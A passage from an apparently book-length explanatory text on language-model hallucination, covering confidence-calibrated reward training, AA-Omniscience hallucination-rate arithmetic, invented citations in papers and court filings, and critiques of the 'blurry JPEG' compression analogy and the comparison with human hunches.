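To avoid this problem, a developer can have the model answer every question and state its confidence. A separate program can then withhold answers below a chosen threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is called the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and its value is then p². The model therefore gains by reporting its confidence accurately and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A random birthday with a stated confidence of 90% earns about −0.8 on average, whereas the same guess with a confidence of 1/365 earns about zero.

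The researchers compared this with a right-or-wrong reward, using Qwen2.5-7B and questions that came with several paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. Calibration error was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 under the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. The improvement in calibration was smaller on six other sets of questions, including closed-book trivia, where the error was 21 points instead of 46.

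Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training a model with a random threshold stated in each prompt and the error penalty set to match. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. They then had the model state its confidence, and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. With the scores rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, this average equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

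This worked much better. Training the four-billion-parameter model only on math also made its stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was still 46 points. Wu and colleagues describe this error as on par with leading models. It is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 points, but a user of either model would still get many confident false answers.

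### Following a stated threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues successfully trained a single model to follow thresholds stated in the prompt. They traced the earlier failure to a routine training step that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation.

Suppose the model replies to a question eight times, abstaining seven times and answering wrongly once. The program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The division cancels out the size of the penalty, so the wrong answer counts as −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A single correct answer among seven abstentions counts as +√7, so in groups like these the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the prompt states. Che and colleagues had found the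 same flaw two months earlier.

Without the division, high thresholds cause another problem, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. A few errors can then outweigh everything else in training. To prevent this, He and colleagues scale down all the rewards at high thresholds, gradually at first and more strongly later. This doesn't change the confidence level at which answering becomes worthwhile.

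A four-billion-parameter model was tested on eight sets of questions in math, science and general knowledge. When the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model did about as well as one trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Of the training results described here, this comes closest to the adjustable abstention that open rubrics are meant to encourage.

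This training works far less well for obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, a larger model with 30 billion parameters got 8.3% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 points over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, compared with 37.2 after right-or-wrong training. A model whose answers were right 9% of the time at every threshold would do about as badly. The trained model abstained more, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues point out that errors on this test more often come from missing knowledge, so the model has few answerable questions to pick out.

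### How far scoring explains the guessing

These experiments show that right-or-wrong rewards can eliminate abstention and that other rewards can restore it. It is less certain that benchmark scores are the main reason released assistants guess, because developers also train on people's preferences and use internal tests that outsiders can't see. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, which fits poorly with the theory. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows which scoring rules would favor a particular safeguard, but it did not change how anyone trained or selected a model. A developer could test the theory directly by selecting one series of models by accuracy and another by scores with an error penalty, then comparing how often they guess.

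Users may also prefer a guess to frequent abstention. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and someone with a casual question might find a model that abstains so often useless. WildBench's instructions reflect a similar preference by ranking a flawed answer above an unhelpful one. None of these training experiments measured what users wanted, so their scores for abstaining are assumptions about its value. As a possible compromise, a model could answer and state its confidence. But some people disregard low-confidence warnings, and Kalai and colleagues admit that "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" is not a natural thing to say.

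People also don't usually tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede this and note that the right threshold depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess too freely when the prompt states none. Without a rubric, GPT-5 abstained on only about 7% of the SimpleQA questions. Open rubrics can test whether a model can adjust its caution, but developers still have to decide how cautious it should be by default.

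A penalty also can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer to which it assigns a very high probability. If the model assigns a probability of 95% to a false birthplace, answering looks worthwhile at every threshold in the table. Training may lower the model's confidence in such answers, but training faces the same limit on information as a probe.

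## Records of errors in released systems

Most of the training experiments and internal measurements used small open models. Evidence about the strongest released models comes from knowledge tests that outsiders run on them, and from counts of false statements found in scientific papers and court filings.

### How AA-Omniscience counts answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models from many developers, runs a closed-book test of specialist knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program based on language models wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy. The models being tested have no search tool, and their instructions are to answer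 only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

Another language model then sorts the replies into four classes. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply such as "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from the totals:

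accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. The net score deducts one point for each error, so answering raises the expected score only above 50% confidence.

GPT-5.5 combined high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. In spring 2026, it had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. The other 6% were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate was the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it didn't get right, which is 37 ÷ 43, or 86%.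 Anyone who takes 86% to be the share of all replies that were false overestimates the actual 37% by more than a factor of two.

The rate can rise when a model learns something. If GPT-5.5 had known the answers to three of those last six questions, it would still have made 37 errors, but its rate would have risen to 37 ÷ 40, or about 93%.

A model that knows little can also have a low rate if it declines to answer when unsure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page shows that the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The model presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have a net score of zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

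### Rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The table shows results on version 1.1. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, and the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The share of wrong answers and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores. Rounding makes some of them imprecise, and the rate for Fable could be from 51% to 63%.

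| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

OpenAI's newest models resemble Claude more than Gemini in hallucination rate. At their highest settings, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable and Astra, the most and second most accurate models, each gave false answers to more than half of the questions they did not answer correctly, although the prompt included an instruction to abstain when unsure.

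Out of 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more correct answers than Carbon and 7 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The circulated figure for Carbon is lower than the one in the table. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". That matches Artificial Analysis's figure of 4% at the medium reasoning setting, but the rate at the high setting is 11%. The phrase "of the time" is also misleading. Voss adds that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of them.

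GPT-5.5 took the older version of the test, so the difference between its 86% hallucination rate and Carbon's 4.2% is not a reliable measure of progress. The change of version probably affects hallucination rates less than accuracy, since removing a question that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but leaves its hallucination rate unchanged. The new and corrected questions could still shift the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra and Carbon took the same version, so the change doesn't affect the contrast between developers.

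The original version is a better guide to progress over time. In late 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate but answered only 37% of all questions wrongly, because its accuracy was higher. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44. It was not among the top three for accuracy, which puts its accuracy at 65% or less and its share of wrong answers at 21% or less. The share of wrong answers from OpenAI's leading models therefore fell by more than half in less than a year.

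The hallucination rate does not always fall from one model to the next. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that independent testing had found a significant reduction in that model's hallucinations. Its rate on version 1.1 was 50%, but the rate for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is 59%. Carbon also has a higher rate than the older Argon. The difference in denominators does not fully explain this increase, because Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions, compared with about 2% for Argon.

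### Why the rates differ so much

All the models in the table faced questions they couldn't answer and had the same instruction to abstain. Argon gave a false answer in 4% of those cases and Opus 5.5 in 50%. Missing knowledge alone can't explain that difference, since Argon knew less. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test, so Google's models have not always had low rates. A change in post-training is the most likely explanation, though the test results don't show what Google did.

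General ability does not explain the differences in hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad set of other tests but had high hallucination rates, while the older Llama 3.1 405B had a low rate.

Scoring may have played a part. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the current index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Developers who want a high rank therefore have a reason to teach their models to abstain. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed gave them no such reason. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's strong result on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. This is consistent with the theory that scoring affects how much models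 guess, but nobody outside Google knows whether the index influenced the training.

A model's score on the index can also fall slightly when it answers more questions correctly and makes no additional errors. Fable now declines or only partly answers roughly 9 in every 100 questions. If it learned the answers to 3 of those, its accuracy would rise by 3 points, which would add 0.3 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 67%, which would subtract almost 0.5.

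The test can't show how many of the false answers are forced choices. Artificial Analysis takes one reply to each question and does not ask for the model's confidence, so it scores a wild guess the same as a confident misconception.

A model may also lack an answer because something is missing from the prompt. In its August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, OpenAI described a test that asked models about charts from scientific papers with the charts removed. The older o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Greater knowledge can't explain the improvement, because it wouldn't reveal what was in the missing images.

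That success did not carry over to obscure facts, as the same model, GPT-5, had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. Detecting that a prompt contains no image is much easier than judging whether a particular date can be recalled accurately, so a developer can nearly eliminate made-up answers about missing images while barely reducing those about obscure facts.

### Invented references

Outside of benchmarks, researchers have counted invented references more thoroughly than any other kind of hallucination, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. A false date in a long report can go unnoticed for years. Models probably invent references because they store little about rarely cited work.

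Early assistants often invented references. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely made up, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025). A larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), checked 69,557 references from ten released models in four academic fields. It found that improvement depended on the provider, so a newer model doesn't necessarily invent fewer references.

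The audit also gives some evidence that each model made up its own false references. When three or more models gave the same reference, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. If the models had mostly been repeating false references from the web, they would often have agreed on the same false ones.

The made-up references also had a typical form. They listed an average of 1.81 authors, fewer than real references did. A classifier given only a reference's text separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.83, even on references from models left out of its training. This agrees with the finding in *Predictable Confabulations* that models fill in a template when they can't recall the details.

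None of the 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for sources contained a formal citation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* concludes from this that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic". The observation is useful for writing prompts, but the conclusion is too strong. A model also doesn't make up a birthday until someone asks for one. The request explains why the reply contains a reference, but not why the model invented one instead of declining.

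An audit of model output can't show how many invented references get past authors and reviewers into published work. Earlier researchers searched for them one by one, typically finding tens or hundreds of suspected cases. This method can produce false alarms, because a database may omit a real reference that is a news article or comes from a journal in another language.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) avoids judging individual references. It measures the share that match no known publication in four large collections, and compares that share before and after language models came into use. Suppose 2% of references had no match in the earlier years, because of misspellings and gaps in the databases, and 2.5% have none now. The extra half a percentage point would be the estimate of invented references, or 5,000 in every million. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

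This is a sensible way to estimate a total, and it doesn't attribute errors that people were already making to language models. But it assumes that those errors would have stayed at the same level. The estimate will be too high if authors now cite more web pages and other sources that databases miss, and too low if reference software has reduced misspellings. It also excludes every invented reference that an author caught before publication, so it can't be compared with the rates from tests of the models.

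### Court cases and the rising count of incidents

Lawyers have submitted invented cases too. Voss reports that by June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

At first sight this is hard to square with the falling share of false answers on AA-Omniscience. But the number of recorded cases depends on at least four things:

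recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those that nobody corrects before filing × share of the rest that someone notices and reports

Better models directly reduce only the second factor, the share of filings with an invented citation. The tracker gained about 1,400 cases in a year, seven times its previous total. If that share had halved in the same year, the product of the other three factors would have had to grow about fourteenfold to produce the increase. For example, four times as many filings prepared with AI and three and a half times the chance of detection would be enough.

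Both kinds of growth are plausible. Lawyers have taken up AI quickly, and after a few well-publicized sanctions, judges and opposing lawyers have more reason to look up every case. But nobody has measured either factor, so the count can't show whether invented citations per filing have become more or less common. The third factor may also have changed, depending on how carefully people check a tool that is usually right.

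The record also lags behind model releases, because a case enters it only after someone has submitted a filing and the error has been exposed. Many of the cases from early 2026 therefore probably involve models from 2025. The models with the lowest hallucination rates have had little chance to affect the count. Google was still offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them.

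Web search makes the comparison harder still. AA-Omniscience tests models without it, but many people use assistants that can look things up. A search for a legal case can reveal that it doesn't exist, if the model runs the search and uses the result. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model also needs some knowledge to search well. For example, it has to understand an acronym in the question before it can look for the right thing. A count of court cases doesn't show which model a lawyer used or whether search was on, so we can't tell from it whether an error came from faulty memory or a failure to check.

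Both records are also selective. An invented case is easy to expose, but a real case with a subtly wrong description may go unnoticed, and a false answer that someone reads at home leaves no public record. The units also differ. The tracker counts a court case once whether it contains one invented citation or fifteen, the study of scientific papers counts references, and AA-Omniscience counts questions chosen for their difficulty.

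Researchers could measure the rate of citation errors in court filings by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year, including years before language models as a baseline. This would remove the effect of courts looking harder for errors. If researchers also recorded which tool each lawyer used and whether it had access to search, they could tell how much of any change came from the models.

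## What the compression analogy explains and where it fails

A court case invented by a language model looks as exact as a real one. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared such errors to those of a faulty photocopier. A JPEG file saves space by leaving out some of an image's detail, and Chiang thinks of a language model as a similar file made from the text of the Web. The comparison works fairly well for facts that a model has stored badly, but much less well for facts that were never in its training data.

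### The copier that changed numbers

In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters. On the copy, all three were labeled 14.13. The computer scientist David Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the Xerox machine cut each page into small pieces, saved one copy of any pieces that looked alike, and reused it across the page. When the software mistook one number for another, such as a 65 for an 85 in a cost table, the wrong number appeared in sharp print.

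Lossless compression lets a program restore the original exactly, whereas lossy compression permanently discards some information. Chiang imagines storing all the text on the Web on a server with only 1% of the space needed. An exact copy won't fit, so a program stores statistical regularities and answers questions with the gist. If it has discarded 99% of the text, we should expect it to make up much of its answers. Chiang therefore calls hallucinations compression artifacts, like the blur in a heavily compressed photo.

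Some details of the Xerox case fit language models even better than Chiang's essay suggests. One copier made the same errors every time, while another printed different wrong numbers on each run. Language models also make some errors that repeat and others that vary.

But Kriesel blames a software bug rather than the file format. The format can also store a small correction for each reused piece, so that nothing is lost. Xerox began releasing a fix in August 2013 (Chiang gives the year as 2014). A language model can't be fixed as easily, because it lacks the space to store a correction for every fact.

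### How a language model compresses text without loss

A language model can, in an exact sense, compress text without loss. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for an item with probability p uses about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors.

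Take the textbook's toy model again, with the text "So long and thanks for". Arithmetic coding divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible next words, in proportion to their probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Part of the line | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0 to 0.44 | 1.2 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.44 to 0.77 | 1.6 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.77 to 0.92 | 2.7 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.92 to 1 | 3.6 |

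If the next word is "the", the program keeps the part from 0.44 to 0.77 and divides it again using the model's probabilities for the following word. At the end of the text, it saves a short binary number that identifies the small part that remains. To restore the text, another program runs the same model. Because the number lies between 0.44 and 0.77, it writes "the" and continues. This recovers every word exactly, including those the model gave a low probability, which take more bits to store.

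The penalty in pretraining is this same quantity in different units. For a birthday that the model can't predict, the penalty of ln 365, or 5.9, equals 8.5 bits. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, first excluding the size of the model and then including it.

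| Compressor | File alone | File and model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's compressed file is about a quarter the size of the one made by gzip, an ordinary compression program, but decompressing it requires Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes. The smallest model in the table beats gzip even when the model's size is added to that of its compressed file, although it had trained on a tenth of the text it was compressing.

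The compressed file still stores a birthday that the model can't predict, using 8.5 bits to specify the date. Training need not lose any information either. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure for compressing a model's whole training corpus. A program encodes the first batch of text with the untrained model, trains the model on that batch, encodes the second batch with the improved model, and so on. The receiver starts with the same untrained model, decodes the first batch, and trains on it to get the model needed to decode the second. Repeating these steps recovers the entire corpus.

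The loss comes from keeping only the model's final parameters (weights) and not the encoded text. When someone asks an assistant for a birthday it hasn't stored, sampling fills in the missing 8.5 bits at random because there is no file to supply them. The invented birthday is much like the output of an arithmetic decoder that receives random digits instead of a saved file, since that decoder writes text with the same probabilities as a model that samples its answers.

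### Limited space and rare details

Chiang's figure of 1% is realistic. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 59 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. Its roughly 600 billion parameters take up 0.6 to 1.2 terabytes at one or two bytes each, which is 1 to 2% of the size of the text. Even at Chinchilla's compression rate of 8.3%, a lossless copy of the text would take up about 5 terabytes. The model can't store all of its training text, so the analogy is right about limited storage.

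The compression analogy also correctly implies that rare details are lost first. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe training as writing a message in two parts, the model and whatever the model can't predict. A small model can shorten the message most by storing grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones. They tested this on artificial data in which some people appeared far more often than others. As they increased the model's size, it learned the most frequent facts first. Small models never learned facts below a certain frequency, even after seeing them many times.

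*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, refines Chiang's compression analogy by noting that models compress some training data more than others. Chiang wrote that a search for an exact quotation would never succeed. But dkg, in *AI as a Compression Problem*, cites research by Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted well-known copyrighted text from commercial chatbots.

A JPEG leaves out variations in color that people hardly notice, and an MP3 leaves out sounds they can't hear. Conklin points out in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that next-token prediction determines what a language model keeps. Retaining one obscure birthday does little to improve those predictions, so training may not preserve it, even though a user may later ask for that exact date.

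Willison (2025) calls a language model a "lossy encyclopedia" and argues that users should learn which questions need more detail than the model is likely to have kept. For a request about setting up a particular circuit board with a particular display, Willison recommends giving the model a correct example to work from.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured lossy compression most directly, in *Learning is Forgetting*. They estimated how much information a model's activations held about the text it had just read and about the text that came next. As the open model OLMo2 7B trained, its activations first gained information about what came next, then slowly lost information about the earlier text that didn't help with prediction. Across six families of models, those closer to the theoretical ideal for compression tended to do better on benchmarks.

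This is good evidence that training teaches a network to discard irrelevant detail. But it concerns the text the network is processing, not the number of birthdays stored in its weights, so a model could discard useless parts of a prompt efficiently and still make up a date. The researchers also did not measure false answers.

### Questions with no original

If a birthday never appears in the training data, compression can't have damaged it. Even a perfect copy of the corpus wouldn't contain the date. To match this kind of hallucination, the Xerox machine would have had to print an area for a room that wasn't on the plan.

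One could defend the analogy by widening "original" to mean human knowledge. According to Conklin, information is lost twice before training begins, because people write down only part of what they know and developers collect only part of what people write. On this view, the birthday was lost when nobody published it. That is consistent, but it gives two very different problems the same name. A larger model can store more of its corpus, but it can't restore a date that the corpus lacks.

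### Why the answers are sharp

The word "blurry" in Chiang's title suggests vague answers, but DeepSeek-V3 gave exact dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. This objection applies better to the title than to the essay. Chiang chose the Xerox case because the copier's errors were easy to read, and he writes that ChatGPT's blurriness doesn't make the picture look less sharp.

Chiang's explanation of how models fill gaps is less convincing. An image program can replace a lost pixel with the average of the pixels around it, and Chiang suggests that ChatGPT does something similar with text. This may fit the essay's example, a lost sock described in the style of the Declaration of Independence. But a model that averaged 365 equally likely birthdays would answer 2 July for everyone. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates look instead like samples from a spread of probabilities that the user never sees.

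Guo and Li make a related criticism of the compression account. A model short of memory could simply forget facts, so limited memory alone doesn't explain why it confidently makes up false claims. They explain this for one idealized case by proving that the most efficient use of memory gives some false claims the same high score as true ones.

### The same weights with different error rates

GPT-5-mini gave far more wrong answers to the SimpleQA questions when the prompt told it to guess, although its weights were the same. The compression analogy doesn't explain this difference, because the errors in a JPEG are fixed when the image is compressed.

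Conklin argues that post-training "changes the codec", meaning that it changes which information the model keeps. That might explain why two versions of a model hallucinate at different rates, but it can't explain why adding one sentence to a prompt changes the rate. A model's error rate depends on how often it abstains as well as on what it has stored.

Another difference is that a language model often has some indication of what it lacks. A JPEG file records how coarsely a program compressed it, but not which details came out wrong. Kriesel notes that wherever a Xerox scan reuses a piece of an image, nobody can prove what the original showed. Language models have internal features for unfamiliar names, and their answers often change when someone repeats a question. But these signals miss many errors about familiar subjects, and the comparison with the copier fits those errors well.

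### New statements, true and false

A photocopier can't add a correct detail that is missing from the page, but Chiang recognizes that good compression can do more than copy. The best way to compress a million sums would probably be to store a calculator program, which could also solve new ones. Chiang took GPT-3's 10% accuracy on five-digit sums as evidence that it had not learned arithmetic. He concluded that models seem to understand mainly because they paraphrase. The GPT-3 result is badly out of date as evidence about current models.

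*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes two experiments in which models went beyond their training examples. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a small model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. After they trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were legal, almost the same as before.

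In the second, Patel and Pavlick showed a model 60 numerical color codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked about colors from another part. The correct name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Because the model could have relied on memorized pairs of codes and names, the researchers also shifted all the codes in a way that preserved the relationships between colors. The model did just as well, at 36%.

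The paper suggests that compression may be how a model forms an internal picture of the board or the spectrum, much as Chiang's ideal program would store a calculator, and it doesn't treat these results as evidence against compression. The results do count against the photocopier analogy, because a photocopier can only reproduce or damage what is on the page.

The same ability to generalize also produces false statements. A model that has learned the usual form of a biography can write a new one, with a birthday in the right format. But unlike the legality of a new Othello move, which follows from the rules of the game, a person's birthday can't be worked out from a general rule.

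Under a test Chiang proposed, the analogy would stop applying when models produce text as good as the text they learned from. One sign would be companies using generated text to train new models. This has happened. Baguettotron-MoE, for instance, was trained on synthetic text. But generated text can be good enough to teach a model grammar or reasoning without supplying missing facts, such as people's birthdays, so models can pass this test and still hallucinate.

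### Mismatched distributions

Kyunghyun Cho defends the comparison at a more abstract level in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?* Cho treats compression as replacing one probability distribution with a similar one that takes less space to describe. JPEG does this to the distribution of natural images, because many slightly different photos become the same image after compression. Training a language model does it to the distribution of text.

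The compressed distribution can differ from the original in two ways. It may leave out things that were likely, which Cho calls mode collapse, or it may make unlikely things likely, which he calls hallucination. Kalavasis and colleagues studied a similar conflict between breadth and validity. Cho adds that making unlikely things likely also lets a model write good sentences that nobody has written before. This kind of mismatch is often desirable in language models, though it is usually a defect in JPEG.

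This version explains new statements much better than the analogy of a damaged copy does. But Cho treats the training text as the original distribution, so a true sentence and a false one that are both absent from that text count as the same kind of mismatch. To tell them apart, we need to know what is true as well as how the two distributions differ.

### Frozen concentrate

A week after Chiang's essay, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offered a different analogy, orange juice concentrate. A factory removes water from the juice, and someone adds water back later. According to the blog post, training similarly removes the randomness from human writing, and ChatGPT adds new randomness. The result doesn't have to match any original. There are many good ways to write a Wikipedia article on a given topic, and an ideal system would pick one at random.

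The post connects this to the Kolmogorov structure function, which splits the description of a text into two parts:

length of the program + log₂(number of texts in the set) ≈ length of the shortest exact description

The program describes a set of similar texts, and the base-2 logarithm of the set's size is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual text. Suppose the set contains 365 versions of a biography that differ only in the subject's birthday. Picking out the true version takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. The assistant lacked these bits when it had only its weights.

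The concentrate explains why answers are sharp and why they change from one attempt to the next. It accounts well for wording, where any version in the set is acceptable, but for a birthday, 364 of the 365 versions are false. The post attributes mistakes to practical algorithms falling short of the ideal, but even a perfect random draw from this set would nearly always give a false date.

A reader of the blog defended Chiang in a comment, arguing that ChatGPT does recreate the "original picture", only inaccurately, if that picture is the knowledge and grammar in the training text rather than its exact wording. Both definitions of the original are reasonable, but they differ over which details matter. The color of the sky in a photo matters to everyone who looks at it, whereas an unpredictable birthday is dispensable in training but important to the person who asks for it.

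### Hallucination as a decompression artifact

Strom-Awn keeps the compression analogy but argues that the flaws in AI-generated text arise after compression, when a model expands a short prompt into a long output. Strom-Awn calls these flaws "expansion artifacts". In one of the essay's examples, a five-minute voice memo becomes a strategy document, then product specifications, then a prototype. Each step needs details that the previous one didn't supply, and the model fills them in. This fits forced resolution well, because the missing information causes no error until someone asks for an answer that requires it.

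Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, make the idea into a general theory. They propose that

hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C)

where C is how much of the original information survives compression and F is the number of outputs that fit what survives. The formula predicts more hallucination about rare facts, which agrees with the evidence. But Yu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and their experiments concern the reconstruction of images of faces, not facts that a language model has learned from text.

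They conclude that hallucination can be reduced only by losing less information or allowing fewer possible outputs, and that training with human feedback treats only the symptoms. The experiments on reward are hard to reconcile with this. When Wei and colleagues stopped counting abstentions as errors in training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave about a third as many wrong answers, though it didn't get more questions right. Abstention could count as allowing fewer outputs, but F would then need a definition that doesn't depend on the error rate it is supposed to predict.

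Guo and Li's proofs about limited memory establish a narrower claim than the general theory, although they call hallucination a natural consequence of lossy compression. Their closed-world assumption rules out coverage errors. More memory would remove the errors they analyze, but not the wrong guesses about birthdays that the training data never mention.

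## How a model's guess differs from a human hunch

People also compare a model's unsupported answers to hunches. Someone with a hunch can't say where their answer came from, and the same seems true of a model that makes up a birthday. The comparison describes fairly well how such answers arise, but it works less well for what people do with a hunch before they say it aloud.

### Intuition as recognition

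Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two found that they agreed on most points, including Herbert Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

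Klein and others studied how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure. Most commanders thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if it seemed likely to fail. The researchers had expected them to compare two. Nurses caring for newborns could sometimes detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did, though at first they couldn't explain how.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting a hunch. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, so a commander can learn to read them. A trader is much less likely to learn to predict a share price, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

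A model's guess at a birthday it hasn't seen can't be a skilled hunch, because a name offers almost no clue to the date and practice on other people's birthdays doesn't help. The model does learn to word the reply well, because sentences are very regular and pretraining corrects its predictions trillions of times. It can therefore write a fluent sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June" with no means of inferring the date.

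Experts can have the same problem, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially and feel just as sure about the separate question of whether its shares are underpriced. Both the analyst and the client find it hard to tell where the analyst's skill ends.

People and models can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Rewarding a model only for correct answers is a milder case of misleading feedback, because it encourages guessing.

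### The case for the comparison

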